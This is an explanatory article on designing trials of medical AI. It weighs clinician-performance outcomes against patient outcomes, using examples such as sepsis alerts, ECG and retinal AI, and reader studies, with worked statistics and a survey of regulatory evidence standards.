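# Choosing outcomes for trials of medical AI: clinician performance, patient outcomes, or both

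## What a trial of medical AI can measure

Medical AI is software that learns patterns from the records of past patients and applies them to new ones. Hospitals use it to look for weak hearts in electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity), for tumours on scans, and for signs that a patient on a ward is getting worse. Such a system may give correct answers, help doctors make better or quicker decisions, or help patients live longer. Any one of these can be true without the others, so researchers have to design a trial around whichever they want to show.

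Research so far has mostly measured the accuracy of the software. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review of alerts in emergency care, covered 11 studies, only three of which measured the care patients received or how they fared. In *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026) searched for studies that gave an AI tool to clinicians in adult general medicine and compared it with an alternative. They screened 438 records and kept nine studies.

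### One alert, from the computer to the bedside

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early antibiotics improve the odds of survival, but the first signs are easy to miss, so a warning system is useful to hospitals. One such system is the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which was developed by researchers at Johns Hopkins University and is sold by the company Bayesian Health, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*.

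The US Food and Drug Administration cleared the company's device on 30 April 2026, and the clearance document, FDA (2026), describes how it works. The software reads 115 items from a patient's electronic record, including laboratory results, vital signs and past illnesses, and updates its prediction within an hour of new data arriving. When it predicts a high risk, "Sepsis Risk High" appears in the record. At the Johns Hopkins hospitals, a doctor or nurse practitioner could then open the alert, look at the analysis behind it, and enter whether they thought the patient had sepsis. If they thought so, they would normally order antibiotics, after which the patient might or might not recover.

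| Link in the chain | What researchers can measure | How the chain can break |
|---|---|---|
| The software raises a flag | Sensitivity, specificity, AUC, how early the flag comes | The flag comes too late, or for the wrong patient |
| A clinician judges the flag | Share of alerts answered, time to answer, correctness of the judgement | Nobody opens the alert, or a doctor wrongly dismisses it |
| The patient gets treatment | Time to antibiotics, share of recommended steps completed | The patient was already on antibiotics, so nothing changes |
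| The patient recovers or dies | Death, organ failure, days in hospital | Treatment comes sooner but makes no difference to this patient |

To score the flag itself, researchers need a reference answer, usually a later reading of the whole record to determine who had sepsis. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the software correctly flags. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the software correctly clears. For example, an alert with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% might monitor 1,000 hospital patients, 20 of whom have sepsis. These round numbers are close to how TREWS performed in its first two years at five hospitals.

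| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| All | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is 16 out of 20 and specificity is 931 out of 980. But a nurse who sees a flag doesn't know which column her patient is in, only that the patient is in the top row, where 16 of 65 people, about one in four, have sepsis. That share is the positive predictive value, and it changes with how common the disease is. Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, point out that in studies submitted for regulatory approval, commonly about half the patients have the disease, mainly because this keeps the studies small. If the same alert, with the same sensitivity and specificity, ran on 500 patients with sepsis and 500 without, it would flag 400 of those with sepsis and 25 of those without, and 94% of its flags would be right.

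Both of those figures depend on the risk score at which a hospital chooses to flag patients. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) covers all possible cut-offs. It is the chance that a random patient with the condition gets a higher score than a random patient without it, so it measures how well the scores rank patients, not whether patients survive.

A trial can also measure how clinicians respond to the AI. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* reports that staff evaluated almost 90% of TREWS alerts, more than half of them within an hour. The TREWS researchers put the usual response to such systems at 6–45% of alerts. Clinicians did not always agree with the alerts they evaluated. Among patients who turned out to have sepsis and whose alerts were evaluated, clinicians confirmed sepsis in 71%, so they rejected roughly three in ten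 correct alerts. They were more likely to do so when the patient lacked the typical symptoms, which is arguably when a warning would have been most useful.

Treatment is the easiest step to time. When a clinician confirmed a TREWS alert within three hours, the median time to the first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter than when clinicians dismissed the alert or left it alone. The timing of treatment also depends a good deal on how an alert reaches the person who can act on it. Taj and colleagues describe a different sepsis system, COMPOSER, whose alerts went to emergency nurses. Antibiotics came sooner only when a nurse acknowledged the alert intending to tell the physician at once.

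The last thing a trial can measure is what happens to patients. CIDRAP reports that patients were 18% less likely to die in hospital when clinicians acted on TREWS alerts. Taj and colleagues report that, among 6,877 patients with sepsis, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower for those whose doctors confirmed the alert promptly than for those whose doctors did not. This is encouraging, but doctors may confirm quickly when the case is clear or the ward is well staffed, and those patients might have done better even without an alert. Taj and colleagues judged the study to be at serious risk of bias for this reason.

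### Why an alert is not like a drug

Unlike a drug, which acts on the body once swallowed whatever the doctor thinks of it, a sepsis flag can help a patient only if someone reads it, believes it and does something they would not otherwise have done, or does it sooner. The FDA clearance reflects this dependence on clinicians, who should not use the flag as the sole basis for deciding that a patient has sepsis. Taj and colleagues likewise argue that all the systems they reviewed improve outcomes only to the extent that a prediction changes what a clinician does.

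A trial of an alert tests the software together with the people who use it and how it reaches them. The same software could save lives in one hospital and do nothing in another where staff have learned to dismiss its alerts. The effect may also change over time. Clinicians who had recently dealt with a TREWS alert were about 1.2 times as likely to respond promptly to the next one, so a result from the first month of use may not hold a year later.

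Some systems leave fewer decisions to clinicians. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, reports on a hospital alert that automatically calls the rapid response team (the staff who rush to a deteriorating patient), without waiting for ward staff to decide. The team came out more often and fewer inpatients died, though this association does not prove that the alert was the cause. Even with this system, the team still decides what to do when it reaches the patient.

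### How a trial makes the comparison

The problem with the TREWS death figures is that doctors' own behaviour determined which group each patient was in. A randomised trial avoids this by assigning patients or clinicians at random to either the AI or a control group. On average the groups then start out alike in everything, including things nobody recorded, so a difference at the end that is too large to be explained by chance is probably due to the AI. The control group usually gets ordinary care, but Taj and colleagues report on a Thai emergency department where it had an older alert that followed fixed rules. With the AI alert, 68.4% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% with the older one.

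Before a trial starts, researchers name a primary outcome, the one measure they will use to set the trial's size and draw its main conclusion. Secondary outcomes are the other results they plan to report. These can support the main finding or warn of harm, but they carry less weight because a trial with many of them will probably find a few differences by chance.

*Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* describes a trial in two San Diego emergency departments that randomised all 66 attending physicians who worked at least three shifts a month. One group received timely feedback on their sepsis care from a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots), and the control group received feedback in the standard way. A registry entry for what appears to be the same trial, reproduced by Syfrah (2026), lists compliance with SEP-1 as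 the primary outcome and death in hospital as the secondary outcome. Under SEP-1, a US government standard, a patient's care passes if staff carry out a set of tests and treatments in time, and otherwise fails.

SEP-1 compliance and time to antibiotics are process measures, which record the care a patient received rather than the patient's outcome. A patient can die after compliant care or recover without it. Researchers use process measures because they respond quickly and directly to what clinicians do, and because there is good reason to think that prompt sepsis care saves lives. A trial that uses only process measures assumes that prompt care saves lives and does not test it.

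The San Diego researchers randomised physicians and put each physician's patients in the same group as the physician. This is cluster randomisation, the random assignment of whole groups instead of single patients. It suits medical AI because a doctor who gets alerts for half of her patients may learn to watch the other half more closely too, which shrinks the difference between the groups. Not every trial guards against this. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), a Taiwanese trial, 39 physicians received warnings about patients whose ECGs suggested a high risk of death. The trial randomised its 15,965 patients individually, so the same physician could have patients in both groups.

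Clusters can be much larger than one doctor's patients. In the protocol of the Saudi SCREEN trial, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, each of 45 hospital wards was a cluster. At first the sepsis alert ran on every ward but was hidden from staff. Every two months, the researchers showed it to staff in five more wards, in random order, until all the wards had it. This is called a stepped-wedge design. SCREEN's alert used a simple bedside score rather than AI, but the same design could test an AI alert. The trial included about 60,000 adults, according to NEJM Journal Watch, and its primary outcome was death in hospital within 90 days.

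HealthManagement.org's summary, *electronic sepsis screening and mortality*, reports fewer deaths with screening but also some unwelcome findings, including more kidney replacement therapy and more infections with *C. difficile*, a gut bacterium that tends to take hold after antibiotics. A trial that recorded only how fast staff gave antibiotics would have missed both the drop in deaths and the possible harm.

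### Whose outcome it is

The main outcome in clinician-centred evaluation is what clinicians judge, decide or do with the AI. The clearest example among the nine studies that Taj and colleagues collected is a trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, half of the physicians with the language model GPT-4 and half without. Their median scores for diagnostic reasoning were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that chance could easily explain. The trial involved no patient care, so it could not have shown a benefit to patients. The San Diego trial also belongs in this category, because SEP-1 compliance measures what staff did.

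In patient-centred evaluation, the main outcome is what happens to patients, such as death, illness events, symptoms or quality of life. SCREEN is an example, as is the Taiwanese ECG trial, in which 3.6% of patients in the alert group died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% in the control group. A trial can enrol many patients and still have clinician performance as its main outcome. Another ECG trial in the same review enrolled 22,641 primary care patients, but its main outcome was how many new diagnoses of a weakly pumping heart their clinicians made. Those diagnoses may well help patients later, but showing this would require separate evidence.

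A dual-centred design treats both clinicians and patients as subjects and sets controls or outcomes for each. The term comes from a sepsis trial by Gao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Rigorous and Cost-effective Clinical Trials for Artificial Intelligence Models*. They object that ordinary trials set controls, such as a placebo or no treatment, only for patients, although clinicians are the ones who receive the AI's advice and react to it.

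"Clinician-centred" outcomes usually measure clinicians' performance, meaning their accuracy, decisions and speed, although the term could easily suggest benefits to clinicians, such as a lighter workload or less burnout. The two can conflict. In the table of 1,000 patients above, staff had to look into 49 false alarms to catch 16 cases of sepsis. Lowering the cut-off would catch some of the four missed cases but add more false alarms, so measured performance might improve while the shift became harder for staff.

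The extra load can also affect patients. Gupta, Chauhan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving sepsis prediction in intensive care with SepsisAI*, describe alarm fatigue, in which frequent false alarms make staff slower to respond and so delay treatment. There was some sign of this at the TREWS hospitals, where clinicians were less likely to evaluate a new alert promptly after a day with many alerts. Counting alerts is a start, and the COMPOSER researchers counted 1.65 per nurse per month, which is a light load. But this measures only interruptions, and to find out whether the nurses were any less worn out, the researchers would have had to ask them.

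## Deciding which claim the trial should support

Before researchers choose a primary outcome, they need to write down the claim they hope the trial will support and who will act on it. "The alert works" is too vague to guide the design. "Emergency doctors give antibiotics sooner with this alert than with the hospital's old one" is specific enough, because it identifies the users, the comparison and the expected improvement. A trial large enough to test that claim will usually be far too small to test whether patients with sepsis are less likely to die in hospitals that use the alert.

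The comparison needs as much care as the outcome. Genin and Grote (2021) complain in *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI* (*Philosophy of Medicine*) that most studies test whether AI or clinicians read images better. But hospitals mostly plan to use AI as a second opinion, and these studies don't show whether doctors do better with it than without it. The doctors in these studies are also at a disadvantage because they see only the image and cannot check the patient's history or ask questions. Even when AI does better, the advantage may not hold up in a later trial. An AI for diagnosing childhood cataracts did better than doctors in a study of past cases but was less accurate than senior consultants in a later randomised trial.

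How much an AI helps clinicians can depend on their experience. Genin and Grote describe a study in which dermatologists diagnosed skin cancer with an AI's help. The less experienced dermatologists benefited a good deal and the experienced ones very little. When experienced dermatologists were confident in their own diagnosis but switched to the AI's, they tended to be wrong. A trial run mainly with trainees would therefore support a claim about trainees, but not necessarily one about experienced clinicians.

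### Six levels of claim

*The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* (Fryback and Thornbury, 1991) sorts the possible claims about a scan into six levels, and evaluators now use the scheme for all kinds of medical tests. The table applies these levels to an AI that checks photographs of the retina (the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye) for damage caused by diabetes.

| Level | What it concerns | The claim for a retinal AI |
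|---|---|---|
| 1 | Technical quality | The photographs are sharp enough for the software to read |
| 2 | Diagnostic accuracy | The software flags damaged eyes and clears healthy ones |
| 3 | Diagnostic thinking | Doctors change their diagnosis, or become surer of it |
| 4 | Patient management | More people with serious damage get treatment |
| 5 | Patient outcomes | Fewer people lose their sight |
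| 6 | Costs and benefits to society | The sight saved is worth what the health system pays |

Clinician-centred evaluation mostly concerns levels 3 and 4, and patient-centred evaluation concerns level 5. It is widely accepted that success at one level does not guarantee success at the levels above it. Fryback and Thornbury also hold that it is necessary for success at those levels, but there are exceptions. *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes* (Staub, Lord and colleagues, 2012) describes a trial in which scans for low back pain made doctors more confident but did not change their treatment plans. Other research found that back pain patients who had scans did slightly better, apparently because the scan reassured them. This would be a benefit at level 5 without one at level 4. The same could easily happen with an AI that shows patients their own results, but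 it is hard to imagine with a sepsis alert, which the patient never sees.

In 1966 Avedis Donabedian, a physician who studied how to judge the quality of care, drew a distinction that explains when a trial can stop at level 4. He separated the process of care from its outcome, and both from structure, such as staffing and equipment. He regarded outcomes as the ultimate test of care, but recognized that they depend on many other things and can take years to appear. Process is quicker to judge, and he thought it a fair measure when it is already known what good care is and the open question is whether patients are getting it. So a trial that measures only what clinicians do can support a claim about patients if earlier research has shown that this care helps patients like those in the trial. Much of the argument over outcomes for medical AI is about how often such research exists.

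### What regulators and payers ask for

For most AI devices, the FDA does not require proof of better patient outcomes before allowing their sale in the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports about 1,450 authorised AI devices. Most went through the 510(k) route for moderate-risk devices, in which the company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market in intended use, technology and tested performance. High-risk devices need a fuller approval based on clinical evidence, but few AI devices are in that class.

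The claim behind a typical clearance is therefore at level 2. The FDA's draft guidance for AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, has one appendix on validating performance and another on usability. The law firm Fenwick notes in *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* that AUC is among the performance measures the draft mentions. The FDA has put a final version of the guidance on its agenda.

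Lunde (2026) reports in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* that, of the 1,357 AI devices the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025, 34 could be linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. A search of registries and journals will miss unregistered, unpublished evaluations, but there would have to be a great many of them to change the finding that few devices have been tested on patient outcomes.

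US law exempts decision support software from clearance if it gives recommendations to a health professional who can check the basis for them independently, and if it meets certain other conditions. One of these, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that the software does not analyse medical images themselves. The rules for generative AI, which produces new text or images, are not yet settled. The FDA issued a discussion paper in August 2026 that, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), sorts devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. The Chamber, a business lobby, wants the FDA to use these two scales to set how much evidence a company must provide.

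In the UK, NICE's *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* (2018), which NICE last updated in 2022, advises the people who buy software for the National Health Service (NHS). NICE is the body that assesses treatments and technologies for the service. Buyers do not have to use the framework. It matches the evidence to the purpose of the product and the risk to patients:

- Tier A is for systems that save money or staff time and are unlikely to have a measurable effect on any one patient's health.
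- Tier B is for messaging, health diaries and general advice on healthy living.
- Tier C is for software that informs or drives clinical decisions, diagnoses a condition or treats it. Most regulated medical devices belong here, and so would a sepsis alert.

A company in any tier should have evidence of performance relevant to the product's purpose, and evidence of economic impact in proportion to the money at stake. A rostering tool that saves nurses time, for example, does not need a mortality trial. NICE often recommends a product before the evidence is complete. A conference abstract, *NICE Evaluations of AI and Digital Technologies* (2026), found that 85% of NICE's published evaluations recommended early or routine access to at least some of the products. The most common essential evidence gap, in 56%, was in effectiveness, because there was no comparison with standard care or follow-up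 was too short.

Payers tend to be stricter in their written guidance. *Health technology assessment of diagnostic tests* (Ferrante di Ruffano, Harris and colleagues, 2023) compared the guidance of seven national bodies that assess tests, including NICE. All seven hold that accuracy alone does not show that a test is worth having. They prefer trials that assign patients to different tests and follow them through treatment to their health outcomes, though most concede that such trials are uncommon. When there is no such trial, Germany's institute commissions new research, while NICE and the Australian committee, MSAC, will build the case from separate studies.

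MSAC is the clearest about claims. Every applicant must claim either that the new test will improve patients' health or that it will leave it no worse, and the claim determines what evidence the committee looks for. *‘Disappointing’: MSAC rejects funding bid for FibroScan* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on an application for a device that detects liver scarring. MSAC was not convinced that paying for FibroScan in people with fatty liver disease would change their care or improve their health. Australia's gastroenterologists replied that new treatments were on the way and asked for the decision to be reconsidered. FibroScan is not AI, but the same reasoning applies to AI, since finding a disease is more useful once doctors can treat it.

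Many guideline panels similarly use GRADE, a system that judges a test by its consequences for patients, as Staub and colleagues explain. An NHS hospital will look at a supplier's answers to the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, a form that covers matters such as clinical safety. The form became shorter in April 2026, according to HTN's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria refreshed* (2026). A completed form does not show that staff will use the product. A hospital that already accepts that prompt antibiotics save lives mostly needs to know whether its own doctors and nurses will act on the alert, which a clinician-centred trial measures directly.

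### The case for measuring clinicians

The argument starts from the fact that the tool acts on clinicians. Genin and Grote agree that AI of this kind is "causally upstream of treatment", which makes clinicians' decisions the natural place to look for an effect. This is a good reason to measure those decisions, but it doesn't show that a trial can leave out patient outcomes. A blood pressure drug acts on blood pressure first, and doctors still want to know whether it prevents strokes.

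Supporters of measuring clinician performance add that the effect on clinicians is large and shows up quickly. In the Thai trial of sepsis alerts, the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour differed by about eight percentage points between the groups. In the Taiwanese ECG trial, the difference in deaths was less than one percentage point, and detecting it took almost 16,000 patients. Khan, Sauve and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient/Industry Trade-off in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, object that researchers already choose quick measures too readily. They cite a finding that only 18% of randomised diabetes trials had a primary outcome that matters to patients in itself, such as amputation or loss of vision.

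Short trials can also mislead because, as Genin and Grote point out, clinicians are still getting used to the software. They may concentrate harder at first because it is new or because they feel they are competing with it, and later they may ignore it or rely on it too much. Genin and Grote advise running trials for longer than a few weeks and tracking how the effect changes. This reduces the advantage in speed, but a six-month trial of doctors' decisions would still finish years before most trials of cancer deaths.

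Another premise is that patients' outcomes depend on much besides the AI, such as their age, their other illnesses and the surgeon's skill. In a randomised trial, these factors add noise to the result but don't bias it, and enrolling more patients compensates for the noise. The more serious difficulty is that when a trial counts only deaths and finds no effect, the developer can't tell which step between the AI's flag and the patient's recovery failed, and so doesn't know what to fix. Genin and Grote think that any AI trial should be able to show how the AI changed decisions about diagnosis or treatment, even when patients do better. That is a good reason to measure clinicians' decisions alongside patient outcomes, but not instead of them.

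Finally, software changes before a long trial ends, so a four-year trial that measures deaths may report on a version that no hospital still uses. *Evidence synthesis to inform model-based cost-effectiveness evaluations of diagnostic tests*, a 2017 review, gives such changes as one reason why trials with patient outcomes are often impractical for tests. The problem is worse for AI, because developers expect to keep updating it. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a company can describe its planned changes when it first applies and then make them without applying again.

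A trial of clinicians' decisions also goes out of date, but it stays current for longer relative to its length. A good result for patients also keeps some value after the next update. If version 1 reduced deaths, the maker of version 2 can argue from a much smaller study that it flags the same patients at least as well and that staff respond in the same way. A bad result loses more of its value, because the company can always reply that the new version is better. Of the four premises, this one probably has the most force for AI in particular, especially where the outcome takes years, as in cancer screening. It has less force for sepsis, where most deaths happen within weeks.

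### The case for measuring patients

Care is meant to help patients, so a correct diagnosis is valuable mainly for its effects on them. Khan and colleagues add that patients and doctors may weigh the results of care differently. A patient may care more about managing daily tasks than about avoiding another health risk, and a trial that only records whether doctors made the textbook decision cannot detect this.

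Plenty of useful software is not meant to make anyone healthier, which is why NICE has a tier A. Patients' health still matters for these tools, because one that saves doctors an hour a day would not be worth using if it made them miss more disease. MSAC's approach seems right here. It lets applicants claim that health is no worse and then add other benefits. These can include what MSAC calls the "value of knowing", the good that a diagnosis does a person apart from any treatment. Genin and Grote mention a related benefit, that a correct diagnosis can spare someone a long round of further tests. Both are benefits to patients, so establishing them means asking the patients or counting their tests.

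Changed decisions may also do no good, or do harm. *Systematic review of the effects of care provided with and without diagnostic clinical prediction rules* (2017) cites an analysis of a large sample of randomised trials of diagnostic tests, in which a test's effect on further tests and treatments did not correlate with its effect on patients. Researchers therefore can't presume that a change in care is an improvement. The lack of correlation doesn't show that changed care never matters, because the trials covered many different conditions and most trials measure patient outcomes too imprecisely for a correlation to stand out.

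A test can change a patient's treatment without improving her health. For example, Staub and colleagues report that magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) of the breast finds extra patches of cancer that ordinary imaging misses. Women with these patches often get more extensive surgery, but it is uncertain whether that improves their health. Women with false-positive MRI findings get more biopsies and sometimes an unnecessary mastectomy. A trial that counted "surgery plan changed" as its outcome would score all of these women as successes. Staub and colleagues advise researchers to specify beforehand which changes in care should benefit patients and to count only those. This is better than counting every change, but it requires researchers to know which changes are beneficial, and they don't know that for breast MRI.

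How much this matters depends on what the tool does. Khan and colleagues see no need for a randomised trial of INTERNIST-1, an early program that suggested possible diagnoses, because in their view it merely replaced the reading a physician would have done. They do insist on a trial for software that decides whether a specialist needs to look at a scan, since a mistake could keep a patient from getting care. The line is less clear than this suggests, because the experienced dermatologists who gave up correct diagnoses were also only getting a suggestion.

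The third argument for measuring patient outcomes is that only they show the net effect of benefits and harms. Suppose an AI leads doctors to treat 10 more cancers and perform 40 more needless biopsies. To weigh these against each other, researchers need to know how much the treatment helped and how much harm the biopsies did. If they follow everyone in both groups for long enough, the patients' outcomes will reflect both.

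A patient-outcome trial nets out benefits and harms only if its outcome is broad enough. Counting only deaths would miss a needless mastectomy. In the SCREEN trial, deaths fell but kidney replacement therapy and gut infections rose, and someone still has to decide how to weigh one against the other. Benefits and harms can also be netted out without a patient-outcome trial. NICE, for example, combines evidence from separate studies in models that count years of life adjusted for their quality. But a patient-outcome trial avoids the assumptions that such a model has to make about how care affects health.

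Genin and Grote favour patient outcomes, with reservations. They write that a trial should ideally show a meaningful effect on health, such as better survival or faster recovery, and that surrogates like diagnostic accuracy are not enough to establish a benefit. They worry mainly about overtreatment, in which AI finds disease that would never have caused trouble and doctors treat it. But they do not think a randomised trial is enough on its own, even with the right outcome. They also want researchers to check that the benefit holds over time and across different patients and clinicians, and to study, through interviews and observation, whether the software damages patients' trust in their doctors, since health could improve while that relationship gets worse.

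### Linked evidence

Researchers can sometimes support a claim about patients without following them long enough to see their outcomes. In this approach, called linked evidence, they show that the AI finds more disease and that doctors treat it, and they take the benefit of treatment from existing trials. To estimate the benefit to patients, they multiply the number of extra cases the AI finds by the share treated as a result, the risk those patients would have faced without treatment, and the proportion of that risk that treatment removes. They then subtract the harms to people with false alarms.

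Sarah Lord, Les Irwig and John Simes argued in 2006 that studies of accuracy suffice when a new test is about as sensitive as the old one but safer or more specific, because the same people get treatment as before, with less harm from the test or fewer false positives. Suppose an update to the sepsis alert in the earlier example still catches 16 of 20 patients but raises 25 false alarms instead of 49. If it catches the same 16 patients, it is better than the old version, and no new trial of antibiotics is needed to show this. The developers should check that they are the same patients, since two alerts with equal sensitivity can catch different people.

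If the new test is more sensitive, it finds extra cases, and the old treatment trials did not include people like them. Lord and her colleagues argued that doctors should wait for randomised trials in these people unless they have the same kind and range of disease as the cases found before, or treatment works about equally well across the whole range. A later paper by Staub and colleagues, including Lord and Irwig, gives more practical criteria: the extra patients must be at high enough risk to need treatment, the relative effect of treatment must carry over to them, and the harm to people with false alarms must be acceptable.

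The retinal AI can pass. In a hypothetical example, a clinic offers it to 1,000 people with diabetes who would otherwise have missed their eye check, 50 of whom have damage that threatens their sight. The software flags 45 of the 50, and 40 get treatment. If 20% of those 40 would have lost their sight without treatment, and treatment halves that risk, it saves the sight of four people. The halving is realistic. In the 1970s a large American trial, the Diabetic Retinopathy Study, found that laser treatment cut the risk of severe sight loss by half or more in eyes with advanced damage. That result applies here because the AI detects the same damage that eye doctors have always looked for, but in people whom nobody was checking. A false alarm leads to an appointment with a specialist, who examines the eye before treating it.

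The laser trials cannot provide evidence for the earlier links. Genin and Grote describe Google's use of a retinal AI in 11 clinics in Thailand. Many of the photographs were taken in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of all images. Those patients had to come back another day, and any who did not return would not have benefited from the software's accuracy. The natural primary outcome for a trial of such a tool is therefore the share of people with serious damage who get treatment, which is a process measure. If the company later updates the software, it can repeat this trial without repeating the laser trials.

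In colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, AI can improve doctors' performance without clearly benefiting patients. The software draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, a growth that can turn into cancer, and doctors remove the polyps they find. Genin and Grote discuss two trials in which such a system helped doctors find more polyps. The extra polyps were mostly small or tiny, and specialists disagree about whether finding them does much to prevent cancer.

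Suppose the AI leads doctors to remove polyps from 100 more patients, and removal prevents 80% of the cancers that would have grown from them. If five of the 100 would have developed cancer, the AI prevents four cancers. If the risk was one in 1,000, it prevents fewer than one cancer for every 1,000 extra patients treated. The detection figures are the same in both cases. All 100 patients also face a small risk of bleeding, and some will need repeat examinations. Genin and Grote warn of interventions "from biopsy to chemotherapy". Chemotherapy seems far-fetched for a polyp a few millimetres across, but the other interventions are routine. A better measure would count only the polyps that would have caused harm, but, as Genin and Grote note, image-reading AI cannot yet identify them.

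Sepsis alerts are somewhere between the two. The evidence for prompt antibiotics comes largely from patients whose doctors had already recognised the illness. An alert that comes hours earlier will also pick up people who are less sick, and some of them will turn out not to have a bacterial infection. Staub and colleagues warn generally that when a test finds disease at an earlier stage, existing evidence may not be enough to infer a benefit. Time to antibiotics is therefore a much stronger stand-in for survival when the alert speeds up care for patients whom staff would have recognised anyway than when it finds patients whom only the alert identifies.

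When linked evidence fails, researchers can avoid a trial of the whole system by randomising treatment only in the group where its benefit is uncertain, as Staub and colleagues recommend. For colonoscopy, this would mean randomly assigning patients whose only finding is a tiny polyp to have it removed or watched. Doctors might be reluctant to leave a polyp in place, and cancers would take a long time to appear. But the result would apply to every polyp detector on the market, regardless of software version.

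## Measuring how clinicians perform with AI

Researchers can measure how clinicians perform with AI by having them judge stored cases such as scans, having them work through written descriptions of patients, or recording what they do in ordinary care. With stored and written cases, every clinician judges the same cases and the researchers usually know the right answers. Ordinary care includes the interruptions, missing information and tired staff that a hospital has to plan for, but the right answer is often unknown.

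### Reader studies

In a reader study, several clinicians judge the same stored cases with and without AI. Researchers score their answers against a reference standard, the best available evidence of who had the disease. According to *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, a 2023 paper, the FDA generally requires such a study when clinicians must interact with a device or interpret its output.

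Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, tested Vis-BUS, software that marks lesions on breast ultrasound and scores how likely they are to be cancer. The team includes the software's developers. Six radiologists read 258 examinations without the AI, then again with it after a two-week break. Each time they decided whether to recall the woman for a biopsy or other tests, and scored the lesion from −100 (definitely benign) to +100 (definitely malignant). Pathologists had confirmed all 129 cancers. Of the 129 benign lesions, 55 had a biopsy result, and the other 74 counted as benign because they stayed stable on scans for at least a year.

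| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, from the graded scores | 0.921 | 0.953 |
| Sensitivity, from the recall decisions | 94.2% | 96.3% |
| Specificity, from the recall decisions | 64.0% | 71.6% |
| Median reading time | 6 seconds | 3 seconds |

Chance could explain the changes in sensitivity and specificity, but could not easily explain the changes in AUC and reading time. The AUC uses the whole 200-point scale, so it reflects small improvements in how readers rank lesions. But recalling a woman is a yes-or-no decision, and the study doesn't establish whether the AI improved it.

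The faster reading with AI is also hard to interpret, because all six radiologists read without AI first and had already practised on these images by the second session. If half had started with AI, practice would have helped both conditions equally. Reading was only three seconds faster, and the timing excluded scanning the patient, comparing the mammogram and writing the report.

Half of the women in this study had cancer. Such a high proportion keeps a study small, but it can also change how readily radiologists call a lesion cancer, which affects both sensitivity and specificity. Kwon and colleagues told the radiologists about the proportion so that they would not misjudge it. Even so, a radiologist who knows that half the lesions are cancer may recall women more freely than in her clinic. The study also excluded lesions smaller than 5 mm and those without a definite diagnosis, though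 radiologists presumably most want help with uncertain lesions.

Readers often lack the patient's history, which could make the AI look more useful than it would be in practice. A good result shows that AI can improve a judgement when a clinician is paying attention to it, but not how often clinicians would consult the software on a busy day or whether their patients would be better off.

### The AUC of a yes/no decision

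Some studies report an AUC for clinicians who answered only yes or no. For such answers, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. This follows from its definition as the chance that a random case scores higher than a random non-case, with ties counting as half. Take the radiologists' recall decisions without AI, and pick one woman with cancer and one without:

- In 0.942 × 0.640 = 60.3% of such pairs, the radiologist recalls only the woman with cancer. These pairs count in full.
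- In (0.942 × 0.360) + (0.058 × 0.640) = 37.6% of pairs, the radiologist recalls both women or neither. These are ties, so they add 18.8%.
- In the remaining 2.1%, the radiologist recalls only the woman without cancer. These add nothing.

The total is 79.1%, which is also the average of 94.2% and 64.0%. With AI, the same calculation gives about 84%.

The same radiologists had an AUC of 0.921 when they used the graded scale. The yes/no figure is lower because yes/no answers omit how suspicious they were of each lesion. Comparing doctors' yes/no answers with the AUC of an AI's graded scores therefore puts the doctors at a disadvantage.

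### Clinicians and cases are both samples

A hospital wants to know whether its own clinicians will do better with its future patients if they use AI. A study includes only a sample of clinicians and a sample of cases, and its results can be misleading if either sample is unusual.

Suppose 70 clinicians judge six cases each, half of the clinicians with AI and half without. This produces 420 answers, but they contain less information than 420 clinicians judging one case each would provide, because a skilled clinician tends to do well on all six. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between clinicians. The number of independent answers that the data are worth is roughly:

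total answers ÷ (1 + (cases per clinician − 1) × intraclass correlation)

When Goh, Gallo and colleagues planned the GPT-4 trial described earlier (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024), they assumed a correlation of 0.05 to 0.15. At 0.05, the 420 answers carry as much information as 336 independent ones, and at 0.15 they carry as much as 240.

Even 240 is too high, because the formula accounts only for the clinicians, and there are still just six cases. If the AI is unusually good at five of those six diseases, all the clinicians who use it will benefit. Recruiting another 700 clinicians would measure the effect on those six cases more precisely, but it wouldn't show how the AI affects performance on other cases.

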